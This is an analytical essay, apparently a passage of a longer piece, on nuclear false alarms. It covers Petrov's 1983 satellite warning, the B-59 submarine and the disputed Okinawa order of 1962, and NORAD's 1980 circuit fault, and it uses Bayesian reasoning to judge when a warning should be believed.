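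This cue was useful partly because of luck with the weather. Forden argues that if the reflections had appeared as hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have mistakenly fired its missiles. That may overstate the risk, given the steps that followed an alarm, but a large count would have removed the reason Petrov mentioned most to Hoffman. The same problem applies to the error of 1978, because training data are supposed to resemble a plausible attack and so tend to pass a check for implausible ones.

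### A new system that was too sure

Petrov had worked on the satellite system since it began in the 1970s. He told Hoffman that it had been rushed into service and was "raw." It had formally entered service in December 1982, nine months before the alarm. General Lata told PIR Center that the system was still in trial operation and not yet connected to the control system. That is hard to reconcile with an alert that reached the General Staff.

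Chatham House adds that twelve Oko satellites had already failed. That was a reason to think the system unreliable, but mostly because failed satellites miss real launches, not because they report false ones. The false alarm rate mattered here, and Podvig has more relevant evidence on it. Histories of the system suggest that false alarms reached the General Staff's command post with some regularity.

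That record was a reason to doubt any warning from the system, but Petrov also had a reason to doubt this one in particular. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 "checkpoints" before the computer would report it, and that he was not sure a real one could have passed them all under those conditions. According to Chatham House, the console displayed a "3," the top reliability grade, which the system should not have been technically able to give at the time.

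If that is right, the rating was evidence against an attack. Suppose a real launch, seen in poor light, would have received the highest rating 5 times in 100, and a fault or strange reflection 50 times in 100. The likelihood ratio would be 0.1, so the highest rating would cut the odds of an attack by a factor of ten. This inference is sound only for someone who knows what rating a real launch would receive, and Chatham House writes that Petrov had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. Without that knowledge, the same reasoning is dangerous, because an officer could treat both low and high ratings as reasons for distrust and never believe any warning.

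The 28 or 29 checkpoints were also much weaker than their number suggests. They all examined the signal from one satellite, so a reflection bright enough to resemble a missile plume could pass every checkpoint, in what is called a common-cause failure. The crew's equipment test could not reveal the error either, because it checked for broken parts and the sensor was working when it detected the reflection from a cloud.

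The satellite picture was a better check. It came from the same sensors as the alarm, so the two were not independent, but it was interpreted by people rather than by the program that had raised the alarm. A mistake in the program would not necessarily mislead them. How strongly their failure to see a missile counted against a launch depends on whether they could have seen a real one. Podvig says only that the picture did not confirm the launch, while Chatham House says bad weather prevented a visual check. If the view was poor, an operator would probably have seen nothing whether or not there was a missile.

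### Radar that could not yet see

Petrov said in 1999 and 2015 that the lack of any warning from the ground radars had influenced him. He considered them more reliable than the satellites. A different command centre controlled them, so they could in principle provide the independent check that dual phenomenology requires.

But the radars could not detect missiles below the horizon. A missile 1,200 kilometres up, near the top of a typical path, is above the horizon only for radars within about 3,600 kilometres. Montana is nearly 7,000 kilometres from the Kola peninsula in north-west Russia, which had a Soviet warning radar. Forden and colleagues estimate that the satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars at most 15. The radars would therefore have detected a real attack roughly 15 minutes after launch, at least ten minutes after Petrov reported a false alarm.

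Three minutes after launch, the radars would show nothing whether or not the attack was real, so the likelihood ratio of seeing nothing is close to 1 and the odds of an attack barely change. By minute 20, the lack of a detection is evidence against an attack, because the radars would probably have detected a real one. Suppose they would have detected 95 of 100 real attacks by then. The chance of seeing nothing during an attack is then 0.05, and the lack of a detection divides the odds of an attack by about 20.

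A rule that ignored this would be disastrous. If "reject the warning if radar does not confirm it" were applied at minute three, it would reject every real attack from Montana. The rule needs a clock and an estimate of when each radar should first detect the missiles, because an empty screen before that time is not evidence either way.

Petrov knew how the radars worked, so it is odd that he gave the lack of radar detections as a reason. He may have remembered the night as one decision, combining what he knew at minute three with what he learned at minute twenty. Journalists may also have confused the radars with the visual check. The BBC refers to "satellite radar operators" who registered no missiles, a description that fits neither the ground radars nor the people watching the satellite picture. The lack of radar detections could have reassured him after the call, but it came too late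 to justify making it.

### Working through the odds

The following example applies Bayes' rule to Petrov's reasons. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose the chance that the United States attacks on a given night is 1 in 100,000. The satellites report a real attack with a probability of 0.95, and on a night without one they give a false alarm with a probability of 0.001, or about once in three years. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.95 divided by 0.001, which is 950. Multiplying the prior odds by 950 gives about 0.0095, a probability of about 0.9 percent, so more than 99 alarms in 100 would be false even with a system this good.

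The small number of missiles makes an attack less likely. If 2 percent of real attacks and 50 percent of false alarms would appear as five or fewer launches, the likelihood ratio is 0.04, and the probability of an attack falls to about 0.04 percent.

In a severe crisis, the prior might be 1 in 100. The remaining steps are the same.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Ordinary night | Crisis night |
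|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | | 0.001% | 1% |
| Satellite alarm | 950 | 0.9% | 91% |
| Only five missiles | 0.04 | 0.04% | 28% |
| Radar silent at minute 3 | 1 | 0.04% | 28% |
| Radar still silent at minute 20 | 0.05 | 0.002% | 2% |

The same evidence that would let an officer confidently dismiss the alarm on the ordinary night would leave a more than one-in-four chance of nuclear attack on the crisis night. Seeing only five missiles on the crisis night makes an attack less likely than not, but still far too likely to ignore. The radars would settle the question if anyone could safely wait for them.

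September 1983 was closer to a crisis than to an ordinary month. Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders were worried about a surprise attack. Still, a 1 in 100 chance of war is very high for a single night. If the chance were that high every night for a month, the total chance of war would be about 26 percent. Petrov seems to have thought the chance was much lower. Relations "couldn't have been any worse," he told the Sun Journal, but to launch such an attack "one would have to be completely crazy."

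The system's newness also belongs in this calculation, but as a higher false-alarm rate rather than a separate line in the table. If a new system gives false alarms ten times as often, the likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 950 to 95, and the crisis-night figure after "only five" drops from 28 percent to about 4. Lowering the odds again because the system was new would count the same fact twice.

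Petrov said more than once that he had been only 50-50. Under these assumptions, an even chance of a real attack after an alarm showing five missiles would require a prior probability of about 1 in 39 that night, which is too high to fit his view that only a madman would attack. He was probably describing how unsure he felt rather than a probability he had calculated.

If Petrov did believe the odds were even, his report is harder to defend. The Sun Journal reports that he declared a false alarm "in a firm voice," which would have left out his uncertainty. He would have informed his superiors better by telling them that the computer reported five launches, that he doubted it, and why.

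Petrov's decision was still reasonable because a mistake would have done little harm. The General Staff already had the computer's alarm, and radars outside his control would have contradicted him within about a quarter of an hour, although he told the BBC that nobody could have corrected an error of his. If Podvig is right about Soviet policy, the leaders planned to wait longer than that. But if Blair is right, those minutes were a large part of the time they had, and a mistaken report would have been much more harmful.

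### Inference, training and hunch

Petrov believed a different officer would have confirmed the attack. He told the BBC that he was the only one on his team with a civilian education and that his colleagues were soldiers taught to give and obey orders. Chatham House quotes Blair, who had met Petrov, making a similar point.

Petrov's scepticism was probably less unusual than he thought, though his knowledge of the software was rarer. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. According to Podvig, only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. The officers who rejected it were also professional soldiers, though checking an unexpected order is a different task from judging satellite data in a few minutes. Podvig also writes that operators generally regarded their warning systems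 as unreliable.

Petrov's best reason came from his training. His superiors had already taught him that a first strike would be massive. During the alarm, he compared that expectation with the five missiles on the screen and used his experience with the computer to question its rating. These steps are enough to make a false alarm the more likely explanation, even with the crisis prior in the table, but they do not explain the certainty of his report. He told Hoffman that he had decided partly on a guess and had "a funny feeling in my gut," and there is no reason to doubt him. Such a feeling can draw on years of working with a faulty system, but it can also be wrong, and Petrov could not tell whether his was right until the missiles failed to arrive.

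## The submarine B-59 and the Okinawa missile crews, October 1962

Petrov could judge whether the number of missiles on his screen made sense, but people in two episodes from the Cuban missile crisis had no such display. Officers on the Soviet submarine B-59 heard explosions around them and had to work out whether war had begun. American naval records confirm the encounter, though witnesses disagree about how close it came to nuclear use. According to one veteran, an American crew on Okinawa received a correctly coded order to launch nuclear missiles and doubted it because it did not fit what they knew of the crisis. His testimony is the only source for the story, and other veterans say it never happened.

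### Explosions as a signal

Four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba on 1 October 1962. Each carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the Americans did not know this. On 23 October, the day after President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, his defence secretary told the Navy to signal the submarines to surface. The signals were practice depth charges the size of hand grenades, according to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002).

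The National Security Archive (2012) has published the notice that explained the procedure. American ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals," and a submarine that heard them should surface heading east. The State Department sent the notice to other governments, including the Soviet Foreign Ministry. The submarine commanders, who had been at sea for more than three weeks when it was sent, later said they never received it. It is unclear where the message stopped between the ministry and the boats.

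On 27 October an American naval group that included the aircraft carrier *Randolph* caught up with B-59. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intercept team on board, recalled in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* that fourteen surface ships were following the submarine and its batteries were almost flat. The temperature in most compartments was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting in the bad air. Explosive charges went off right beside the hull, and Orlov compared it to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. After about four hours, there was a stronger explosion, which he took for a practice depth bomb.

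The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff in Moscow. That was poor evidence of war, because a submerged boat with unreliable communications would often fail to make contact in peacetime too. The crew's other news came from snatches of American public radio. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was travelling on B-59. In *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997), he said the crew concluded that the situation was tense, but learned only after returning home that it had been on the verge of war.

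### What the witnesses describe

In Orlov's account, Savitsky lost his temper while the boat was still underwater. He summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready, shouting, "Maybe the war has already started up there." Then he consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different version in a 2012 interview that the National Security Archive (2022) summarizes. He said the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft and ships confronted it at night. Savitsky thought the boat was under attack and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling,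 called Savitsky back and calmed him.

In his own talk, Arkhipov says that aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the tower, shone searchlights and fired more than 300 cannon shells. He says the captain could instinctively have ordered a dive after the first burst, and that once the boat was under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at it or around it. "That is war," he adds. The talk doesn't mention the nuclear torpedo or any part he played in stopping its use.

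| Witness | Where he was | When the danger came | Why it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On B-59, but not on the tower | Under water, after hours of explosions | Savitsky controlled his anger and consulted two officers |
| Ketov | On another submarine | After surfacing | The stairway was blocked, and Arkhipov recognised the signals |
| Arkhipov | On the tower with Savitsky | After surfacing, and only as a hypothetical | The searchlight blinded Savitsky, who then saw the shots going past |

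The National Security Archive treats the accounts of Orlov, Ketov and two other members of B-59's crew as confirming that Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the torpedo. But none of the four witnessed the exchange on the tower, and Orlov does not describe such a dive in his published recollection. Savitsky may have had two outbursts, or the story of a single event may have changed as it was retold.

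The witnesses also had reasons to tell the story in a particular way. Arkhipov was angry that a newspaper had revealed the incident, and he considered the disclosure part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. In *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, a review of two books on the submarines, Drent (2003) warns that both contain far-fetched elements, probably because they rely on forty-year-old memories. Burr and Blanton wrote in 2002 that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given the order. Ten years later Ketov, one of those commanders, said that Savitsky had given it.

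A draft report the commanders prepared in December 1962 contains nothing about an incident on B-59. The National Security Archive infers that the commanders meant to keep it secret. But they would also have left it out if nothing had happened, so the omission is weak evidence of whether an incident occurred.

Savitsky probably believed briefly that he was under attack, and he probably spoke of using the nuclear torpedo. It is much less certain that anyone began to prepare it. Orlov said Savitsky gave the order to the responsible officer in person, while Ketov said the order never reached that officer. In *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, Savranskaya (2005) concludes from interviews and documents that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons on more than one occasion.

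Arkhipov's argument is even harder to reconstruct. Orlov reports only that Savitsky consulted him. If Ketov was right, Arkhipov looked at the ships and aircraft and recognised what they were doing, without reasoning about American strategy. While B-59 was under water, the best evidence against an attack was probably that it was still intact, because fourteen ships trying to sink a submarine whose batteries were flat would have had a good chance of sinking it in four hours. But nobody reports that Arkhipov or anyone else on board made this point.

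### Who could fire the torpedo

*Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) repeats a popular account in which three officers on B-59 had to agree to a launch and Arkhipov refused. This account may originate with Orlov, who mentions three men conferring but doesn't describe a rule that gave each of them a veto.

The evidence about the rules for using the nuclear torpedo is contradictory. Drent compares two books. In one, the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi writes that only a special order from the defence minister could authorise its use. In the other, by the retired American officer Peter Huchthausen, an admiral gives oral permission to use it if the Americans attack. Drent finds Huchthausen's version less credible because it appears in imagined dialogue, and because a commander later in the same book opens sealed instructions that match Mozgovoi's account.

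But Ketov also remembered oral instructions. *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Stricker, 2023) quotes him as saying that Vice-Admiral Rassokha gave the commanders three cases for using the torpedo: a hole in the hull below the waterline, a hole above it from gunfire after surfacing, or an order from Moscow. Ketov said Rassokha then advised them to use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards. The written and oral instructions may have differed, which would have left each captain to choose between them.

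Each nuclear torpedo had a designated officer who slept beside it and held the keys needed to load it, so the captain did not have sole control of the weapon. On a sister boat, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered the nuclear torpedo's tube prepared. Burr and Blanton relate that the designated officer told him the weapon could not be armed without permission from headquarters. Shumkov later told his subordinates that he had never intended to fire the torpedo and had wanted to impress the political officer.

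Savitsky had no authority to fire under either set of rules, because Moscow had sent no order and nobody reports a hole in the hull. Rassokha's first two cases are close to a formal alert criterion, since a crew or a pressure sensor can establish whether the hull has a hole. They could still mislead, because a collision could have holed the boat without any intent to attack, and Arkhipov says that American destroyers cut across B-59's path at dangerously short range. The rule for conventional weapons was looser. A captain could use them without orders in case of an "armed attack," and Arkhipov said that whether cannon fire counted as one depended on how the captain read the situation.

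### The Okinawa order

In the early hours of 28 October, John Bordne was on duty at Bolo Point, one of four American sites on Okinawa for the Mace B, a nuclear cruise missile. *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota, 2015) reports his account. A coded launch order arrived by radio from the operations centre at Kadena Air Base. The crew checked the order's codes against those they already held, in three stages, and all the codes matched.

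Two things still troubled the launch officer, Captain William Bassett. First, the American alert scale, DEFCON, which runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 for war, stood at 2. In an account quoted by History News Network, Bordne said his colonel had told the crews they would be within five minutes of launching if the alert reached level 1, so an order to launch at level 2 seemed to have skipped that level. Second, only one of the crew's four missiles had a target in the Soviet Union, and the crew did not understand why they should attack countries that were not involved in the crisis.

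Bordne said in Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near-launch* that a lieutenant at another launch centre was going ahead with the launch, so Bassett sent two men with pistols to stop him. He said he then suggested that the major who had sent the order might have made a mistake, because the major had not sounded upset. By his account, Bassett asked the major to confirm or cancel the order, and within seconds got a nervous reply cancelling it.

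### Why other veterans reject the story

Six airmen who served at the Okinawa missile sites during the crisis disputed this account in interviews with Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the American armed forces. Gene Stirewalt, whose team reviewed the actions of launch crews, remembered three alerts during his shift that day but nothing like a near-launch. He was sure his team would have been deeply involved in the inquiry after a near-launch. Dave Cooper said Bordne could not have known the missiles' targets. Bassett is dead, and Air Force historians found no record of the event.

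Ota had written that a second, anonymous veteran confirmed the story. But Stars and Stripes found a man it identified as that source, who had served on Bordne's crew. He said he had been in the power room and knew nothing of a launch order until Bordne told him about it decades later.

Mindling (2025), in *Near Nuclear Launch*, disputes the details of Bordne's story. He maintained Mace missiles in Germany and co-wrote a history of them, but left the story out because he could not verify it. He found no evidence that Pacific air forces ever went to DEFCON 2, and the only American force he found that did was Strategic Air Command. He adds that Mace missiles were on permanent quick-reaction alert, so the DEFCON level did not affect whether crews were ready to launch. Carlo Croce, a former launch officer, told him that crews had no launch keys and no information about targets, but Croce served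 on Okinawa from 1965, and procedures may have changed by then.

Bordne replied to Stars and Stripes that he alone had clearance to discuss the event, and that the veterans who contradicted him were jealous or lying about having been on duty. Neither claim answers their technical objections. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, who has studied nuclear accidents, told the newspaper that the story could be true even if official records did not mention it, because the military sometimes covers up embarrassing events.

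It is still disputed whether any launch order arrived, and the current evidence favours the doubters. Mindling himself thinks something unusual may have happened on that shift. A misread message, or an alert that the crews later remembered as more serious than it was, would fit most of the testimony.

### Would the crew's doubts have been sound?

The reasoning in Bordne's account is worth examining even if the event did not happen, because a launch order sent by mistake could still have matching codes.

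The alert level could have been strong evidence of a mistake if commanders normally raised it to DEFCON 1 before ordering a launch. If, to use invented figures, one genuine order in ten and nine mistaken orders in ten would reach a crew at a lower level, then receiving an order at a lower level would divide the odds that it was genuine by nine. But if Mindling is right that these missiles stood ready at every level, a genuine order could easily have come at DEFCON 2, and the level would have been only weak evidence of a mistake.

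The targets were weaker evidence that the order was a mistake. The Mace B had a range of about 2,300 kilometres, so from Okinawa it could reach much of China but only the south-eastern edge of the Soviet Union, and American war plans of the period included targets in China. Planners had chosen the targets before the crisis, so the crew would have read the same list whether the order was genuine or mistaken. Their objection to the targets was a reason to think the attack wrong or senseless, but little reason to think that nobody had ordered it.

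Asking the major to confirm was the best check in the story, because it produced new evidence at the cost of a few seconds.

### Stored values and intentions

A program could easily have compared the launch order with the alert level. DEFCON is a number, and software can hold any launch order that arrives when the number is not 1. It could also send the order back for confirmation, as Bassett reportedly did. Its designers would have to decide what it should do if no answer came, since an attack might have destroyed the headquarters. The check would also offer little protection against a common-cause failure, in which the same confused officer or faulty computer both sent the order and changed the alert level.

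Checking the targets would be harder. A program could compare each target's country with a list of enemies, but somebody would have to decide during the crisis which countries belonged on the list.

Instruments on B-59 could have counted the explosions, estimated their force and detected a hole in the hull. If Moscow had passed on the American notice, a program could have compared the explosions with the announced signal. But the notice did not arrive, so a computer on board would have lacked it just as the officers did. Even with the notice, hours of explosions would not have closely matched the announced "four or five." An enemy who knew the procedure could also have used signalling charges to bring a submarine to the surface and then sunk it.

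A sensor might establish that the cannon shells were passing alongside the boat, but the pilot could have been attacking with bad aim or trying to intimidate the crew. Telling which requires a judgement about the pilot's intent, based on such things as the searchlights, the repeated passes and the destroyers' signals. Arkhipov says there were twelve overflights, and that the later ones worried the crew less.

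Savitsky had time for that judgement partly by accident. Arkhipov says the searchlight came on one to three seconds before the firing and left Savitsky physically unable to give an order. By the time he could see again, it was clear that the shots were going past. An automatic system that ordered a dive at the first burst would have put the submarine under water before the second, unable to see where the shells were landing.

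## NORAD in June 1980 and the two-sensor rule

In the Okinawa story, an officer asks headquarters to confirm a suspicious order. American officers made a comparable check in June 1980, when screens at two command posts showed Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The warnings came from NORAD's computers. The officers checked them against the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bomber force, later added this check to its duty officers' instructions.

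### Twos among the zeros

At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, and the controller told the crews to shut the engines down but stay on board. Soon afterwards SAC's display showed ICBMs, and then the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched missiles. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, listened to the conference call that night and described it as "eerie," according to the National Security Archive.

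The reported missiles were errors in test messages. NORAD constantly sent these messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. They had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The fault was in a 46-cent integrated circuit, according to the National Security Archive. It was part of a multiplexer, the device that packaged NORAD's conclusions into messages. When the circuit failed, it changed some of the zeros to 2s, so 000 might become 002 or 200. The positions of the 2s, and the command posts that received them, varied at random.

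In the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), a memo to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown blamed the false alerts on the faulty circuit, inadequate error checks in the computer programs, and the NORAD crew's inability to see the messages they were sending. He wrote that fixing any one of the three beforehand would have prevented the alerts or ended them sooner.

A parity bit is a simple error check, an extra digit that records whether a message contains an odd or even number of ones. In binary, 2 has a single one and 0 has none, so a parity bit attached before the fault would have exposed one false 2 but missed two, because the changes would have cancelled out. NORAD's computers also removed and restored simple checks as messages moved through the system, and a check calculated after an error matches the erroneous message.

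Brown's remedy was a cyclic redundancy code. The sender treats the message as one long number, divides it by a fixed number and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division, and a burst of errors will almost always change the result. Installing the code would keep the main warning computer out of full operation for another three months. Brown thought the delay worthwhile because engineers still did not know what had physically gone wrong in the failed circuit board, and the system contained 552 broadly similar boards that nobody could replace quickly. But the code would not catch a report that was already false when NORAD sent it, because it checks only whether the message changed on the way.

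### Three reasons for disbelief

Within minutes, every command post had concluded that the data were false. Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the display did not follow the sequence of a real launch, and different command posts were receiving very different numbers.

The best of these reasons was that no sensor had detected missiles. The satellites and Pave Paws, the radar built to detect submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to SAC as well as to NORAD. The faulty multiplexer could not affect those direct lines. A real submarine attack should have appeared on them too, so a warning that came only from NORAD pointed to a fault there.

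The other two reasons depended on the fault being erratic. If the circuit had put the same 2 in the same place on every line, the command posts would have agreed with one another and the display would have been steadier. A logical pattern also proves little when the false data come from a simulation, as in November 1979, when exercise data reached the live displays.

Even the check against the sensors could have misled people if a real launch had happened at the same time. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that the false alerts might have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Less than three months earlier, sensors had detected the four missiles that Soviet forces fired in training. If the circuit had failed during that exercise, officers would have had to compare the missiles' numbers and courses, not just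 check whether there were any. Such coincidences are more likely when there are more launches to detect. Hayes cites 6 to 20 missiles as typical of a quiet shift at the American base that operates the warning satellites, while forces in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day.

The false data returned on the afternoon of 6 June. NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as before to find the fault, and it reproduced the error. SAC and the Pentagon received indications of ICBMs, and SAC crews started their engines again. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the information was "almost identical" to that of 3 June, but this time officers did not call a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater do not say whether NORAD had told SAC about the test, but SAC's instructions required the alert either way.

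### What a conference set in motion

The three levels of conference, from missile display to threat assessment to missile attack, gave people a chance to reject a warning before it reached the President. Any of the four main command posts could call the first level, a missile display conference.

The following counts come from Hart and Goldwater and from *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant.

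| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences | Missile attack conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 | 0 |
| All of 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 | 0 |

From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held about one threat assessment conference for every 37 display conferences on possible threats. The number of possible threats kept rising after that. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the rise does not show that the system was becoming less reliable.

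Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with false data in NORAD's computers, caused by exercise data in November 1979 and a faulty circuit in June 1980. The other two began with real objects that sensors had detected, a falling rocket body in October 1979 and the Soviet training launch in March 1980. Because of those two, Marsh cannot be right that the sensor site had no indication of a launch in every such case. Asking the site to confirm its data would have exposed the computer errors quickly, but it would not have settled the October case, because the radar itself had misidentified the object.

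A misleading radar report could leave very little time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false warning, probably the one in October 1979, that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile. Odom later said the call made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

On 3 June 1980, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident. All the command posts already believed the data were false, and the officer wanted to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference also triggered standard precautions. A crew prepared the aircraft from which commanders could direct Pacific Command's forces if they lost their headquarters. The aircraft took off even though NORAD's commander had by then confirmed that there was no threat.

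The National Security Archive calls the reasons for this flight mysterious. Hart and Goldwater's account suggests that the crew was simply following a procedure that nobody had told it to stop. One aircraft in the air did little harm, but a more dangerous precaution could continue in the same way if the people who start it cannot cancel it equally fast.

The senators also noticed "an air of confusion" after the staff had decided the data were wrong. They asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. An officer who has just traced several false missile reports to a bad circuit may blame the next report on the same fault. The officer may also be too busy looking for the fault to notice new evidence.

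This led them to consider checklists, which they thought would be very useful in a real attack, when people would be under great pressure. But they doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every scenario. They also asked whether training gave controllers the right balance between following a checklist and using their own judgement. They left both questions open, although a research laboratory was already studying how people worked with the warning computers.

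### The new instruction at SAC

Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had formal instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of a missile attack. The instructions did not require a check on whether the indication was plausible. On 3 June the duty officer followed them even though NORAD had said by telephone that it saw no launches.

The new instruction required the duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors before alerting the force. The rule applied "under most conditions," and Hart and Goldwater do not list the exceptions. This comparison had provided the strongest of the three reasons for disbelief, and now it no longer depended on whether a particular officer thought of it.

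The check worked less well for ICBMs than for submarine missiles. SAC received satellite data directly and could compare it with warnings of either type. But data from the northern radars used to confirm an ICBM attack went only to NORAD, so SAC had only the results from them that NORAD passed on.

The direct lines could also fail. If NORAD reported an attack while a sensor line was dead, an officer applying the rule mechanically would find no match and might reject a true warning. A sound rule has to distinguish a working sensor that has detected nothing from one that has stopped reporting. It also has to specify what to do when a sensor stops reporting, since every minute on the telephone reduces the bombers' chance of escape.

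Other changes dealt with the disagreement between command posts. NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages, along with alarms that sounded whenever it sent a missile warning. It also removed the spaces for missile counts from the test message, so stray digits in the filler could no longer look like an attack. The remaining reason for rejecting the warning was that the display made no sense as a launch, and engineers did not turn this into a rule. A program could reject some impossible sequences, such as a falling total of launches, but a controller can recognise a strange display without a definition of every way it could be strange.

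Brown told Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert, and that the government had to rely on "human safeguards." Sagan criticises defence officials for blaming such events on cheap chips or individual mistakes instead of the design of the system. That is a fair criticism of some public explanations, but Brown's memo to Carter identified two design problems. Marsh reports no false alarms after 1980, while the National Security Archive cites Blair as saying that warning failures continued without triggering alert measures. Both accounts can be right, because Marsh does not count errors that NORAD resolved through routine procedures.

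### The arithmetic of two sensors

Comparing NORAD's message with the sensors' data can reveal a fault in the message, but not errors in the data itself. To catch those errors, the American system relies on dual phenomenology, in which a radar has to confirm what an infrared satellite has detected.

Suppose each of two sensors has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a false alarm during some period, and a 95 percent chance of detecting a real attack. If their errors are independent, the chance that both give a false alarm is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that both detect a real attack is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Requiring agreement makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, but raises the chance of missing a real attack from 5 to almost 10 percent.

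Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a common-cause failure makes both sensors appear to report an attack. The total chance of a false alarm is then about 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011, or roughly 1 in 900.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 in 100 | 95% |
| Either of two sensors | About 1 in 50 | 99.75% |
| Both sensors, independent errors | 1 in 10,000 | About 90% |
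| Both sensors, with a common-cause failure | About 1 in 900 | About 90% |

In the last row, the shared fault causes about ten of every eleven false alarms. Better sensors would hardly help, because cutting each sensor's own false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would lower the total only from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 1,000. In Bayes' rule, the shared fault reduces the likelihood ratio of a double alarm from about 9,000 to about 800.

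The multiplexer at NORAD handled reports based on both satellite and radar data. If it failed, an officer who saw only its output might have believed that both kinds of sensor had detected an attack when neither had.

Turner worked out a more elaborate example in 1969, with three independent warning systems. Each has a 95 percent chance of warning of an attack by 20 missiles and gives two false warnings a year. A system issues a warning when it counts eleven launches within five minutes, but a count of eight is enough to corroborate a warning from another system.

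| Warnings required | Chance of detecting the attack | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.99% | 6 a year |
| Two of three | At least 99.3% | 1 in 31 years |
| All three | About 99.6% | 1 in 24,000 years |

Requiring all three systems to agree reduces detection only slightly because the standard for corroboration is lower. If each system had to count eleven launches, the chance that all three would agree during a real attack would be only 86 percent. A second sensor can therefore be useful even if its evidence is too weak to justify a warning by itself. Turner preferred the two-out-of-three rule as the best combination of detection, false warnings and speed among the rules he examined.

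These very low rates hold only if false detections by different systems are independent, and Turner warned that they might not be. He also showed that even a little dependence within one system can cause many more false warnings. In his model, random false detections produce two false warnings a year if the computer counts each natural event once. If it mistakenly counts some events two or three times, so that about a tenth of the false detections come in pairs or triplets, there are 8 to 12 false warnings a year, although the total number of false detections stays the same.

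Marsh used a similar assumption to estimate the risk of accidental nuclear war. She assumed that all sensors together produced one false alarm a year, based on the six threat assessment conferences from 1978 to 1983. An accidental launch during a supposed ICBM attack would require a second false alarm to begin within 27 minutes of the first, leaving three minutes of overlap to carry out the launch. Dividing the 525,600 minutes in a year by 27 gives one such coincidence about every 19,467 years.

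She called the estimate cautious because it counts two failures in the same family of sensors as confirmation from different families. But it also assumes that failures are independent, which makes it less cautious than it looks. If only one false alarm in a thousand came from a fault that misled both families at once, the expected wait for a double false alarm would fall to about 950 years. Nobody has measured that proportion, and a few years without a double false alarm cannot show that it is small enough.

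### The cost in minutes

A rule that requires two sensors to agree cannot produce an answer until the slower one has reported. Turner gives the example of one system that provides 20 minutes' warning and another that provides 10. If the first warning needs corroboration, the pair provides only 10 minutes, and extending the first system's warning to 25 minutes would not change that.

Marsh estimated how long a president who waited for both families of sensors would have to decide. In her model, NORAD's commander reports low confidence when only one family detects a launch and high confidence when both do. The second family provides confirmation 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. If a launch order takes three minutes to carry out, waiting for high confidence leaves the President 17 to 21 minutes to decide during an ICBM attack and zero to three minutes during a submarine attack with a 12-minute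 flight. If the order takes six minutes to carry out, which Marsh considered more realistic, the President has no time to decide during the submarine attack, even if confirmation arrives early.

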